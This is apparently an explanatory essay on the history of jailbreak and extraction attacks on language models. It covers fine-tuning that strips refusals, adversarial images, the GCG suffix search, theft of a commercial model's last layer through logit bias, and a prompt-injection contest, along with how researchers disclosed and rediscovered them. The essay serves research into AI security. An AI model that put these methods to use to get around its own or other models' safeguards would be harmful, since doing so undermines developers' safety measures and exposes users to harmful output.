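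### Training a model out of its refusals

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, usually to improve it at a particular task. In the autumn of 2023, five preprints showed that it could also remove a model's refusals. Yang and colleagues posted *Shadow Alignment* on October 4, and Qi, Zeng and colleagues posted *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* the next day.

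*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) followed on October 31. The same three people published *BadLlama* with Pranav Gade that day. Zhan and colleagues extended the attack to GPT-4 on November 9. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reviews several of these results.

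| Team | First posted, 2023 | Main target | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | October 4 | Open-weight chat models | 100 harmful examples removed the safeguards |
| Qi, Zeng and colleagues | October 5 | GPT-3.5 and the smallest Llama 2-Chat | A tiny harmful dataset removed safeguards, and harmless data weakened them |
| Lermen and colleagues | October 31 | Llama 2-Chat, up to the largest size | Refusals fell to about 1%, for under $200 |
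| Gade and colleagues | October 31 | Llama 2-Chat, middle size | Cheap removal of safety training |
| Zhan and colleagues | November 9 | GPT-4 | 340 harmful examples removed the safeguards |

Lermen and colleagues give the clearest before-and-after figures. Meta's largest Llama 2-Chat model refused 744 of 783 harmful questions. After the researchers trained it further, it refused five and scored about as well as before on two tests of general ability.

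The five teams used much the same technique, but their attackers had different access to the models. Someone with a downloaded copy of Llama 2 can train it in private, while someone attacking GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 has to send the training examples to OpenAI, which can screen them. Qi and colleagues found a way around the screening. Training on harmless examples also weakened the safeguards, though less than harmful ones did, so a customer could weaken the safeguards by accident.

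Yang's and Qi's papers are strong evidence of independent discovery because they were posted one day apart, which was too little time for either team to copy the other's experiments. The other three papers are much weaker evidence. *BadLlama* and the paper by Lermen and colleagues came from one group, so they count as one discovery. That group posted 26 days after Qi's paper, and Lermen and colleagues describe both earlier results as related work without claiming to have reached theirs independently. Zhan's team posted five weeks after Qi's. The five papers therefore represent two discoveries that were almost certainly independent and two more that may have been.

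Qi's and Zhan's teams told OpenAI about their results before publishing. Lermen and colleagues mention no report to Meta. A report could have helped Meta plan later releases, but as Lermen's team points out, a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. The team instead withheld the altered model, the training data and their exact methods. This stopped others from downloading the altered model, but anyone who wanted to repeat the attack could already read two other papers about it.

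### Altered pictures

The image attack applied a ten-year-old method to a new kind of chat model. On June 22, 2023, Qi, this time with a mostly different team, posted *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) posted *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* four days later. Both teams used a model's gradient to alter a picture until the model wrote text that its developers had trained it to avoid.

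Qi's team and Carlini's team used the same image attack technique but got somewhat different results. Qi's team made a single image that got a model to comply with many different harmful requests. Carlini's team tried only to make particular toxic words appear in the answer. They used the image attack partly as a contrast to existing methods for finding attack text, which had mostly failed on a safety-trained model.

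Neither team rediscovered adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues cite both 2013 papers, by Biggio's and Szegedy's teams, and set out to test a known weakness on a new target. Any specialist in adversarial examples could have had the same idea on first seeing a chat model that accepted images. That may be why two teams produced the attack within days of each other, whereas the original gradient attack took years to appear.

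More image attacks followed. In July, Bagdasaryan and colleagues hid instructions in pictures and sounds, which made their attack a prompt injection rather than a jailbreak. Bailey and colleagues posted *Image Hijacks* on September 1, and on September 21 Dong and colleagues reported fooling Google's chatbot Bard with altered pictures. The June papers had been public for at least three weeks before any of this work appeared, so these results are weak evidence of how soon others would have found the attack if Qi and Carlini had not published.

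The question of notifying vendors hardly came up in June, because the teams attacked open-source research models. Carlini and colleagues chose them because the public could not yet use the image features of GPT-4 or Google's Gemini. Seven of the eleven people on Carlini's paper worked at Google DeepMind, so at least one company building a model with these features knew about the problem before releasing it.

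### Common triggers

Two of the three clusters followed soon after new models or services made the attacks possible.

| Trigger | Date in 2023 | First matching preprint | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source chat models that accept pictures | April | Qi's image paper, June 22 | About two months |
| Meta releases Llama 2 | July 18 | *Shadow Alignment*, October 4 | 78 days |
| OpenAI opens GPT-3.5 to fine-tuning | August 22 | Qi's fine-tuning paper, October 5 | 44 days |

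Researchers had less reason to look for the fine-tuning attack on open models before Llama 2, because few of those models had much safety training to remove. Vicuna, a popular chat model from March 2023, gave unsafe answers to 57% of the English requests in Deng's tests without any attack, compared with 0.6% for Llama 2-Chat. Lermen and colleagues describe the largest version of Llama 2 as the most capable open-weight model when it was released, and Meta had put a great deal of work into its safety training. Cheaper training methods also mattered, because they let a small team alter a model of that size on a single rented processor.

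OpenAI's new fine-tuning service prompted an attack even more directly. Outsiders could first fine-tune GPT-3.5 on August 22, and Qi and colleagues published an attack that used the service 44 days later, on October 5. Writing a paper takes weeks, so they must have discovered the attack well before then. A company that opens a feature like this should probably expect capable outsiders to find its obvious weaknesses within weeks.

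No comparable product launch prompted the translation attack. ChatGPT had been answering in many languages since November 2022, ten months before the three papers. By the autumn, however, attackers had new research to build on. In July 2023, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt explained that safety training can fail wherever a model has abilities that the training does not cover. Yong and colleagues describe their attack as an example of this. The 520 requests they translated came from the paper by Zou and colleagues, also published in July. The cipher paper followed in August.

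Published attacks can therefore trigger further discoveries themselves, as Ozment noted of new classes of software flaw. If so, the claim that "others would have found it anyway" is partly true because earlier teams published. We can't tell from the translation papers how long the attack would have taken to appear if Wei's team, Zou's team and the cipher team had all kept their work private.

### The effect of a September deadline

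The deadline for submitting papers to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the largest conferences in machine learning, was September 28, 2023. Researchers often finish a paper for a deadline and post the preprint in the following days. The three translation papers and the first two fine-tuning papers appeared 4 to 12 days after the ICLR deadline.

At least two of the five, Deng's and Qi's, became ICLR papers. Conference records don't tie the other translation papers to the ICLR deadline. Yong and colleagues presented theirs at a NeurIPS workshop, and *All Languages Matter* eventually came out in the proceedings of a language-processing conference. But workshops have deadlines too, and a paper rejected by ICLR can appear elsewhere later.

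A rough calculation suggests that the translation papers did not fall so close together by chance. All three teams tested versions of OpenAI's models dated June 13. Suppose each had posted on a random day in the following six months. The chance that three random points in a period of length T all fall within a span r is

3(r/T)² − 2(r/T)³

With r = 8.2 days and T = 182 days, this is about 0.6%. The figure overstates the evidence against coincidence, because people notice such clusters only after they have formed. Still, something probably influenced all the dates, and a deadline is the obvious candidate.

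A shared deadline can make two discoveries look much closer together than they were. If one team has an idea in June and another has it in September, both may submit on September 28 and post preprints within days of each other, although the ideas came more than two months apart. Preprints can also appear in a different order from the discoveries. Deng's team posted last of the three translation teams, but its work has the earliest dated trace, from September 1. Carlini's image paper was submitted to NeurIPS, whose deadline was in mid-May, so much of that work was probably finished five weeks before the preprint appeared.

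Model release dates limit how far apart two teams' discoveries of the same attack could have been. Llama 2 was released on July 18 and Qi's team posted on October 5, so Yang's and Qi's teams must have got their results on the models released that summer within 79 days of each other. The limit is much looser for translation attacks, because anyone could have tried them on ChatGPT from the day it opened.

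Deadlines also preserve evidence of independent rediscovery. Because everyone was working toward the same few weeks, several teams finished before they learned about each other. If Wang's team had posted in July, Deng's might have seen the preprint and dropped the project, and nobody would now know that a second team had been close. The October papers are good evidence that several teams were independently pursuing the same ideas that summer, though they are poor evidence of the exact lag.

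### How well the attacks work on later models

Translation alone no longer works well on commercial models. In 2023, translating requests into Zulu worked on GPT-4 53% of the time. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, tried four African languages on seven models released in 2024 and early 2025. Only DeepSeek's model gave harmful answers to more than 10% of single translated requests (17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili). Their test used fewer than 50 requests, and newer models have since replaced the ones it covered.

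Marx and Dunaiski overstate the improvement by comparing their Swahili result with an 83.5% rate from Deng's paper. Deng's team got that rate on ChatGPT by combining translation with a ready-made jailbreak prompt. With translation alone, the Swahili rate in 2023 was 7.9%.

Conversations that approach a harmful request over several messages still worked on these models, even without translation. In English, 53% to 84% succeeded, depending on the model, compared with 42% to 71% in Swahili. The rates were lower in Zulu and Xhosa, apparently because poor translations garbled the requests. The conversations all came from a collection of earlier successful jailbreaks, so the rates are higher than a newcomer should expect.

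The fall in single-request success suggests that developers extended their safety training to more languages. Two of the 2023 teams had also tested remedies. Deng and colleagues gave ChatGPT extra safety training in ten languages, and its unsafe answers outside English fell from 10.2% to 4.0%. Wang and colleagues greatly reduced unsafe answers in four languages by telling the model to think in English first. It is unknown whether developers acted because of these papers.

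Fine-tuning attacks have been more persistent, at least on open-weight models. In 2025, Fraser and colleagues trained two small open-weight models on harmless question-and-answer data, and both became more willing to answer harmful requests in every run. The effect was much smaller when they trained one of the models on its own answers to the same questions, which suggests that the new material caused the change rather than the training process itself.

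A later study by some of the same researchers found a less consistent pattern. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on harmless tasks such as school mathematics. Safety usually got worse early in training and then partly recovered. The two largest models ended about as safe as they had started, one model improved, and only the smallest got worse overall. Some of the apparent decline in safety arose because an automated judge wrongly marked meaningless one-letter answers as unsafe.

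Both studies used harmless data, so they concern accidental damage rather than deliberate attacks. Fraser and colleagues still describe fine-tuning as a known weakness that malicious users can easily exploit. Vendors that offer fine-tuning can screen the data, but screening is less effective against the harmless-looking examples that Qi's team used.

Altered images remain mainly a problem for models whose weights the attacker can obtain. In 2024 Schaeffer and colleagues tested image jailbreaks on more than 40 open models and found that an image made for one model rarely worked on another, which makes it hard to jailbreak a commercial model that the attacker can't download. An attacker who downloads an open-weight model can still compute its gradients, as Qi's and Carlini's teams did in June 2023.

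## Automated search for jailbreak text, 2023

The altered pictures of June 2023 were easy to make because each pixel can change slightly, so an attacker can follow the gradient in small steps. Text consists of tokens, and replacing one with another is too large a change for the gradient to predict its effect well. On July 27, 2023, Zou and colleagues published a search method that worked on text despite this. It finds a string of mostly meaningless text that a user can add to a harmful request. The string makes the model begin its answer by agreeing, after which it usually goes on to answer the request.

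The team ran the search on open-weight models, then tried the strings on commercial chatbots. An attacker who tried several strings could get GPT-3.5 to attempt 86.6% of 388 harmful requests, compared with 1.8% without a string. The rate with strings was 46.9% for GPT-4 and 2.1% for Anthropic's Claude 2.

Zou and colleagues predicted that any dedicated team would eventually find such an attack. They pointed to the handmade jailbreaks already circulating, but those used a different technique and are weak evidence of when someone else would have automated the search. Earlier search methods are better evidence, as is another team's failure a month earlier to break a chat model with them.

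### Earlier search methods

*HotFlip* (2017) used the gradient to pick small changes, such as replacing a single character, that would fool a text classifier. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for strings that would work on any input. Some of their strings made GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, produce racist text, and strings found on one model also worked on others.

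*AutoPrompt* (2020) used a similar search for a helpful purpose, to find prompts that bring out what a model knows. It dealt with models that fill in missing words, but it notes in its conclusion that the method "can be trivially extended to standard language models". *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (March 2023) introduced ARCA, which searches for a prompt that leads a model to a chosen output, such as a toxic phrase.

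Zou and colleagues call their method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a simple extension of AutoPrompt. AutoPrompt picks one position in the string and looks for a better token there, while GCG compares replacements at every position. The researchers ran both with the same goal and amount of computing.

| Test | Vicuna, AutoPrompt | Vicuna, GCG | Llama 2, AutoPrompt | Llama 2, GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
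| Model writes an exact harmful text | 25% | 88% | 3% | 57% |
| Model attempts a harmful request, with a string made for that request | 95% | 99% | 45% | 56% |
| Model attempts unfamiliar harmful requests, with one string for all | 98% | 98% | 35% | 84% |

On Vicuna, the 2020 search was nearly as good as the new one at getting the model to attempt harmful requests. To attack Vicuna, a second team would therefore have needed only the idea of using the old search for a new goal. But Vicuna's refusals were much weaker than Llama 2's. On Llama 2, when each search had to find a single string that worked across many requests, the new search's success rate was more than double the old one's.

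According to Zou and colleagues, nobody had done this before because earlier researchers mostly wanted to fool text classifiers. Such an attack is convincing only if the altered text keeps its meaning, so strings of junk seemed pointless. That can't be the whole explanation, because Wallace's team had already dropped that requirement in 2019. Zou and colleagues also suggest that getting harmful content out of a model became a sensible aim only once models were powerful enough to produce it.

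If so, the nearly three years between *AutoPrompt* and the July paper make the attack look harder to find than it was. Vicuna, released on March 30, 2023, gave outsiders a capable chat model that refused some requests and whose gradients they could compute. Zou and colleagues published 119 days later.

### The tests that failed in June

Carlini and colleagues tested attacks on text as well as pictures in their June paper. They tried ARCA and an older method called GBDA, let each choose up to 30 tokens, and counted an attack as successful if the model wrote a specific toxic word or short phrase. ARCA succeeded up to 84% of the time on GPT-2, which had no safety training. On Vicuna, neither method succeeded more than 8% of the time.

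To find out whether Vicuna was robust or the attack methods were weak, Carlini and colleagues built puzzles that were known to have solutions. They tried vast numbers of short strings on GPT-2 until some produced a rare output, then checked whether ARCA and GBDA could find any string that did the same. ARCA solved 11.1% of the puzzles and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, ARCA still solved only 30.6%. The team concluded that existing methods were too weak to test safety training, and conjectured that a better one might defeat it. The July paper, published 31 days later, confirmed this conjecture.

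Carlini had been publishing attacks on neural networks since at least 2017, and few teams were better qualified. The June paper is a counterexample if "any dedicated team" means any skilled group that spends a few weeks on the problem with existing tools. But Carlini and colleagues were testing other people's methods, not trying to invent one, so their result doesn't show how long they would have needed to build a better search.

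They may also have been unlucky in their choice of tools. They skipped the older methods of *HotFlip* and Wallace's team because ARCA generally beats them, and reported no test of AutoPrompt. In the July tests, AutoPrompt got Vicuna to write an exact harmful text a quarter of the time. The two papers set different tasks, so their percentages aren't directly comparable, but GBDA almost never worked on Vicuna in either.

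The June paper and the December 2023 revision of the July paper share two authors, Carlini and Milad Nasr. But neither Metz (2023), reporting on the attack for the New York Times, nor Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models* mentions them among the researchers. They probably joined after the first release, in which case people outside the June team developed the attack.

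In June, Carlini and colleagues had published a conjecture and called on others to explore it, so the July paper by Zou and colleagues was not an independent rediscovery of something Carlini's team had already found. Zou and colleagues cite the June paper, and credit it and one other with the observation that a model forced to start a harmful answer tends to continue. By publicly describing the gap, a well-known team probably increased the number of people trying to fill it.

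### Whether anyone else had found it

The closest thing to an earlier discovery is a side experiment by Qi, Huang and colleagues in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Large Language Models* (2023), posted 35 days before the July paper. To show that attacking with images was easier than attacking with text, they replaced their altered image with 32 tokens of text, chosen by an improved version of the *HotFlip* search. They attacked a 13-billion-parameter model built on Vicuna, and the same text had to work with many harmful requests.

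| Type of request | Harmful answers without an attack | With the text string | With the strongest picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on identity groups | 26.2% | 58.5% | 78.5% |
| Disinformation | 48.9% | 68.9% | 91.1% |
| Violence and crime | 50.1% | 24.0% | 84.0% |
| Hostility toward humanity | 20.0% | 26.7% | 63.3% |

(The last column uses the picture that the team could alter without limit.)

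The string more than doubled the rate for one type of request and halved it for another. Qi and colleagues had chosen it to make the model more likely to write 64 hateful sentences, not to make it agree to requests, which may explain the uneven results. Their experiment is in the same class as the July attack and uses a closely related search, but it didn't produce a reliable jailbreak. They counted the result in favor of attacking with pictures, since the text search had needed about 12 times as much computing and worked less well.

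This near miss is the best support for Zou and colleagues' prediction. A separate team had used an automated text search against a safety-trained chat model and partly succeeded, and a better choice of goal might have been enough for it to succeed fully. But the team moved on even though it had the necessary parts, and both June papers would have led a reader who wanted a quick result to work on images.

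No one is known to have independently published a full equivalent before July 27 or soon after. Lapid, Langberg and Sipper came closest in September 2023 with *Open Sesame! Universal Black-Box Jailbreaking of Large Language Models*. They evolved strings by keeping and recombining the ones that worked best, which required no access to the model's gradients. They had already published gradient-free attacks on image models, so they may have started this work before July. But they cite Zou and colleagues, present their method as a way around a limitation of the July attack, and use the July paper's collection of harmful requests, so their work can't count as a clearly independent rediscovery.

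The lack of a second finder before publication is only weak evidence against the prediction. Suppose the attack had been easy enough that some other team had an even chance of finding it in any six months, which means a hazard rate of 1.39 a year. The chance that nobody else would find it in the 119 days after Vicuna's release is

exp(−1.39 × 119/365) ≈ 64%

Probably no one else would have found even an easy attack by then. Teams also take weeks to write up a result, which further shortened the period in which a rival paper could have appeared.

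Zou and colleagues kept their prediction in the December 2023 revision, and in later talks they stressed how simple the attack is. In the lecture *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned LLMs*, Wang, Zou and colleagues describe it as "somewhat involved, but pretty simple". But a method that is simple to explain afterward can still be hard to think of. Kolter (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, also mentioned having worked on such attacks for "actually quite a while", so the team that found this one was hardly typical.

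### Why later variants are not rediscoveries

*Claudini* (2026) collected more than 30 later attacks derived from this one. That number doesn't prove that others would have found the attack independently, because the later teams could read the paper, run its published code and test their ideas on its collection of harmful requests.

The number of variants can't help show whether the prediction was right. Publication would have led to dozens of them whether the next team to find the same result in July 2023 was a week away or ten years away.

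The variants show that many groups had the skill and computing power to build attacks of this kind once they knew that one worked. This widespread ability supports part of the prediction, but the variants don't show how soon anyone else would have thought of using it this way. Somesh Jha, a security specialist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Google, told Metz that the paper was "a game changer". Experts don't usually describe an obvious next step that way, but Jha may have been referring to the paper's consequences rather than how hard the attack was to find.

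Publication also made it impossible to measure how long an independent second discovery would have taken. That would have required the first team to keep the attack private, as Preamble did with prompt injection.

### Blocked strings and new ones

According to Metz, Zou and colleagues told OpenAI, Google and Anthropic about the attack earlier in the week of its release. The team published some working strings and held others back. Knight (2023) reported in WIRED that each company had blocked the published strings but had no general defense. Kolter sent Knight new strings that worked on both ChatGPT and Google's Bard, and said the team had thousands of them.

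The strings' success on commercial models depended heavily on which models the team had used to make them. *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, August 2025) reports tests of how well the strings carry over among 13 open models. Six had learned to refuse through preference training, which uses comparisons between better and worse answers. Strings made with Zou and colleagues' best combinations of models had almost no effect on any of the six. Strings made for one size of Llama 2 didn't work on the next size up.

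With the original setup, Meade and colleagues got similar results on the original models, including transfer to GPT-3.5, though little to GPT-4. They attribute their different conclusion to their wider choice of models rather than to an error in the July paper. Zou and colleagues had suspected something similar in 2023, because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers, and a string that works on Vicuna may well work on ChatGPT too.

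A second team might not have recognized the attack, depending on which model it tried first. When Meade and colleagues ran the search directly on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 for up to 24 hours, it raised the share of harmful answers by an average of only four percentage points. A dedicated team that started with that model could have concluded, as Carlini and colleagues had in June, that text search still didn't work. Starting with Vicuna and then trying ChatGPT gave a far more striking result.

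### The attack in 2026

Researchers still use the 2023 attack as a starting point. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (July 2026) reuses the attack's mathematical objective and describes its strings as transferable, despite the doubts Meade and colleagues had raised.

The original search required a lot of computation, which was one of its weaknesses. It runs for 500 rounds and tests 512 candidate strings in each, or 256,000 tests for one harmful request. *Faster-GCG* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) cut that number and still achieved an average success rate of 78.1% on five safety-trained models. The rate was 88.7% on Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model. An attacker needs a model's weights to run either search on it directly.

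*Claudini* had AI agents design better versions of the attack. The agents started with 33 published methods and could test each new version automatically. The best published method succeeded on 47.5% of 40 test requests against an open-weight safety filter from OpenAI. Claude Opus 4.6 designed one that succeeded on 80%. Most of the progress came from recombining parts of older attacks and adjusting their settings, and new ideas were rare.

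The agents did much worse when they started with only the 2023 attack and an internet connection. Opus 4.6 found one of the missing published methods online, while GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting the original attack.

The study also provides limited evidence on how often automated searchers duplicate each other. In one task, Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, separately arrived at the same idea. In the test against OpenAI's filter, however, two separate runs of Opus 4.6 produced very different methods that worked about equally well (75% and 80%). Even copies of the same model can therefore succeed with different techniques.

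Zou and colleagues also made their attack by combining published parts, which is what these agents do best. An attack whose parts are all public would probably be rediscovered sooner in 2026 than in 2023.

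## Extracting the last layer of commercial models, 2020 to 2024

In 2020, Nicholas Carlini and 13 colleagues had the idea for an attack that copies part of a commercial model. Unlike Zou and colleagues, they kept their attack private long enough for someone else to find it. They published it on March 11, 2024, and a second team posted almost the same attack three days later.

Researchers call this kind of attack model extraction, or model stealing, because the attacker works out a private model's internals from its answers. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) extracted the complete last layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. They also learned the size of that layer in two versions of GPT-3.5.

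### What a model's outputs reveal

To choose the next token, a language model first reduces the text so far to h numbers, where h is the model's hidden width. The last layer is a table of weights, W, that turns those numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than h; in Meta's LLaMA 7B, for example, 4,096 numbers become 32,000 scores. The scores can therefore vary in only 4,096 independent ways, so once someone has collected 4,096 independent, complete sets of scores, every new set is a weighted sum of earlier ones. Counting the independent sets gives the width.

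Suppose a model has a vocabulary of four tokens and a width of two. One prompt produces the scores (1, 0, 1, 2) and another produces (0, 1, 1, −1). A third produces (2, 3, 5, 1), which is twice the first list plus three times the second. Every later prompt also produces a mixture of those two lists, so an outsider can conclude that the width is two.

The same outputs reveal the last layer, up to a transformation that the attacker can't determine. If x is the list of hidden numbers, the scores are

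Wx = (WG)(G⁻¹x)

for any invertible h × h matrix G. A model with WG as its last layer and G⁻¹x as its hidden numbers would give exactly the same answers. The attacker ends up with WG and no way of knowing G.

Commercial services did not show complete outputs. OpenAI's API, through which customers' programs query its models, reported probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. But it also let customers raise or lower the score of any token, a setting called logit bias, and a customer could combine the two features to gradually reconstruct the other probabilities. On November 22, 2023, Morris, Zhao and colleagues described a way to do this in *Language Model Inversion*. They wanted complete outputs for a different purpose, to work out the hidden prompt that a developer had given a model. In their main test they recovered 27% of prompts exactly.

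### The second team's starting date

The first team's dates come from its blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). The second team, at the University of Southern California, included Matthew Finlayson.

| Date | Carlini's team | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Has the idea but sees no interesting use for it | |
| October 2023 | Realizes that it would work on commercial APIs | Finlayson posts a paper that relies on the same property of models |
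| November 2023 | Builds a working version | Morris and colleagues publish their way of recovering complete outputs |
| December 2023 | Tells the vendors | |
| February 1–19, 2024 | | Finlayson's team collects nearly 6,000 complete outputs from GPT-3.5 |
| March 3, 2024 | | OpenAI changes its API, shortly after Google |
| March 11, 2024 | Publishes | |
| March 14, 2024 | | Finlayson's team publishes |

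Both companies made their changes after a 90-day embargo. Ninety days before March 3 is December 4, so Carlini's team probably sent its reports in the first few days of December. By February 19, about ten days before the embargo ended, Finlayson's team had rediscovered the attack and had everything it needed to measure the width of GPT-3.5.

Finlayson may have started much earlier. The October 2023 paper proposed a better way of choosing a model's next word, but the method required knowing the space that the model's outputs occupy. That was a reason to look for a way to find that space for closed models too. Finlayson also worked out a faster method of recovering complete outputs and explained it in an undated note, *Obtaining logprobs from an LLM API*. He contributed the method to *openlogprobs*, a software library written for Morris and colleagues' paper. On February 13, 2024, another programmer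 proposed a change to the library, *Fleshing out OpenAIModel* (briteroses, 2024), that already referred to this method.

OpenAI may have provided a common trigger during the embargo. On December 20, 2023, it published a guide, *Using logprobs*, that showed developers how to read token probabilities from its chat models. The guide would have drawn attention to one of the two features the attack needed, but it's unclear whether it influenced Finlayson's team.

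There is no evidence that the attack leaked to Finlayson's team, although a leak is possible because Carlini's team had shared it with several companies. Finlayson's earlier work led naturally to the same idea. OpenAI's change to the API can't have been the hint, since Finlayson's team had finished collecting its data 13 days before. Finlayson's team also designed its method to tolerate OpenAI's API returning different results for the same query, a problem Carlini's team apparently didn't have.

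There is no sign that Finlayson's team told any vendor. They credited Carlini's team with alerting OpenAI and didn't think the leak called for a fix. Since they hadn't promised anyone to keep the attack secret, they could have published as soon as they had their results. If they had done so on February 19, the attack would have been public for almost two weeks before OpenAI changed its API.

The three days between the papers are weak evidence of the time between the discoveries. Finlayson's team cited a web page they consulted on March 12, so they were still working on their paper the day after the other paper came out. They had probably planned to publish later and hurried once they saw it.

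One team described the other's work as "a very similar approach". Both attacks use logit bias to help reconstruct complete outputs, then count how many are linearly independent. Carlini's team also extracted the last layer of OpenAI's two small models and checked it against the real weights. Finlayson's team found the space that the layer's outputs occupy but only suggested how one might recover the layer itself.

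### The lag from the idea and the lag from its usefulness

The length of the lag depends on when one starts counting.

| Starting point for Carlini's team | Time until February 19, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Has the idea (2020) | 3.1 to 4.1 years |
| Sees that it works on commercial APIs (October 2023) | 111 to 141 days |
| Builds a working version (November 2023) | 81 to 110 days |
| Tells the vendors (early December 2023) | 77 to 80 days |

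All of these are upper limits, because Finlayson's team may have had the attack before they finished collecting data.

The lag from October 2023 matters much more to a decision about publishing than the lag from 2020. For three years the idea's inventors saw no practical use for it, outsiders had little reason to search for it, and keeping it quiet protected nobody. By December 2023 Carlini's team knew that any customer could use it against OpenAI or Google, and they had to judge how likely someone else was to find it in the next three months.

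The simple model with a constant hazard rate shows how far apart the two answers are. If the expected wait is 3.6 years, roughly the time since the middle of 2020, the chance of rediscovery within 90 days is

1 − exp(−0.247/3.6) ≈ 7%

If the expected wait is four months, the chance is about 52%. One case can't establish either rate, but a team that judged the risk from its own three years without a known rediscovery would have badly underestimated it.

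The date when the attack became possible is harder to establish. Carlini's team noticed in October 2023 that it would work, but the models whose last layer they extracted, ada and babbage, belonged to the GPT-3 family, which OpenAI had been selling for years. Until some point in 2023, the API could also report probabilities for the tokens in a customer's own prompt, which would have made the attack cheaper. So commercial models were probably vulnerable well before anyone took advantage of it, and the change in late 2023 was that capable people had begun to look. ChatGPT had made the internals of such models far more interesting, and the paper by Morris and colleagues supplied a public tool for part of the attack.

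In 2021 Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues published a related method, which extracts a private last layer from a model whose other layers are public. Carlini and colleagues call part of their attack "quite similar" to it. The mathematical limit on a model's outputs had been in print since at least 2018. The parts of the attack were available for years before anyone combined them, as with the gradient attack on image classifiers.

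### A flaw or a way to inspect models

Carlini's team treated the attack as a vulnerability for vendors to fix. They got OpenAI's permission before extracting any weights from its models, deleted the data afterward, and sent advance copies of the paper to every company that might be affected. OpenAI confirmed the team's figure for the width of GPT-3.5, which the team withheld at OpenAI's request.

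Finlayson's team thought the same leak was useful to customers. If a company replaced or retrained the model behind its API without telling anyone, the space of outputs would change, and customers could detect that. Two models almost never share a space, so a single complete output is enough to identify the model that produced it. This could expose a company that sells somebody else's model as its own. The team saw little harm to vendors in any of these uses and recommended leaving the APIs as they were.

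The difference may be partly due to where the researchers worked. Nine of the 14 people on the first paper were at Google DeepMind and one was at OpenAI, while Finlayson's team studied commercial models from outside. Finlayson still holds the same view. In a lecture at the University of Southern California, *Accountability and Forensics in the Era of Closed Language Models* (Finlayson, 2026), he gave students proposals to debate, including a law requiring APIs to reveal token probabilities. He also conceded that anyone with access to a model's scores can forge its signature, which makes the method less useful against a determined cheat.

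OpenAI asked Carlini's team to keep GPT-3.5's width secret, but this achieved little. Three days after the team withheld it, Finlayson's team published an estimate of about 4,096. Their measurements gave a width between 4,600 and 4,650, but they suspected that errors had inflated the figure and that the true width was a power of two. They had tested a slightly later version of the model, and OpenAI never said publicly whether they were right.

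Carlini and colleagues cite Finlayson's work in the conference version of their paper as evidence that the attack was simple to find and that malicious actors "are also likely to discover the same vulnerability". They presumably didn't have this evidence when they decided to publish, because Finlayson's paper came out later. His work only partly supports their prediction about malicious actors, because he was a specialist who had already published on this property of models and had helped write the software for recovering outputs. A criminal would have needed similar knowledge and a reason to want the last layer, and Carlini's team saw "no immediate practical consequences" of having it.

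### A small change to the API

The embargo produced a defense because this attack depended on only two API features, whereas the four months in which Preamble kept prompt injection private produced none. Anthropic did not offer logit bias, one of those features, so its models had never been exposed.

OpenAI didn't have to remove either feature. In the forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now*, a customer explained that since March 3 logit bias had still influenced which token the model chose, but no longer changed the probabilities the API reported. At about the same time, customers could see probabilities for 20 tokens instead of five, according to another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?* OpenAI still offers logit bias on some models in 2026.

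The change made the attack more expensive but still possible. Carlini's team found that the attack cost about a tenth as much when the attacker could use both features together. They had estimated that extracting the last layer of one GPT-3.5 version would cost $8,000, so after the change it would cost around $80,000. That price would deter a curious customer, but not a rival company that wanted the layer.

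Finlayson's team argued that expense alone was a weak defense, and described a way to get complete outputs from GPT-3.5 with about 1/25 as many queries. But the method works only for someone who already knows the space of the model's outputs, so it would help someone monitoring a familiar model more than someone trying to steal the layer for the first time.

To close off a small risk, vendors took away a feature that some legitimate users relied on. The customer who described OpenAI's change had been using logit bias to get probabilities for chosen tokens, and the code had stopped working. Whether the added protection justified the loss depends largely on which team was right about the value of inspecting closed models.

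Some later work on such leaks has come from the same people, who already knew about them. Finlayson co-wrote *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and Morris, 2025), which uses the limited space of outputs to recover hidden prompts more accurately. Carlini and Florian Tramèr, both from the first team, worked on *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues). They could tell which number format a model used for its scores from the 20 probabilities returned by a single query, and found that OpenAI had switched to a less precise format between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

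## Jailbreak contests and online communities

At least two teams worked out how to extract a commercial model's last layer, but nobody knows how many others tried and failed. Contests are more informative here because the organizers know roughly how many people are attacking the same target and record the successes.

### Two prompt injection contests

The HackAPrompt contest ran in May and June 2023. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023), the organizers' paper, reports that more than 2,800 people wrote over 600,000 prompts. In each of the ten challenges, entrants added text to a developer's prompt to try to make the model print a set phrase or reveal a secret key. The organizers had thought their prompts were robust, but entrants solved nine of the ten challenges within a few days. Nobody solved the tenth, which allowed only emojis.

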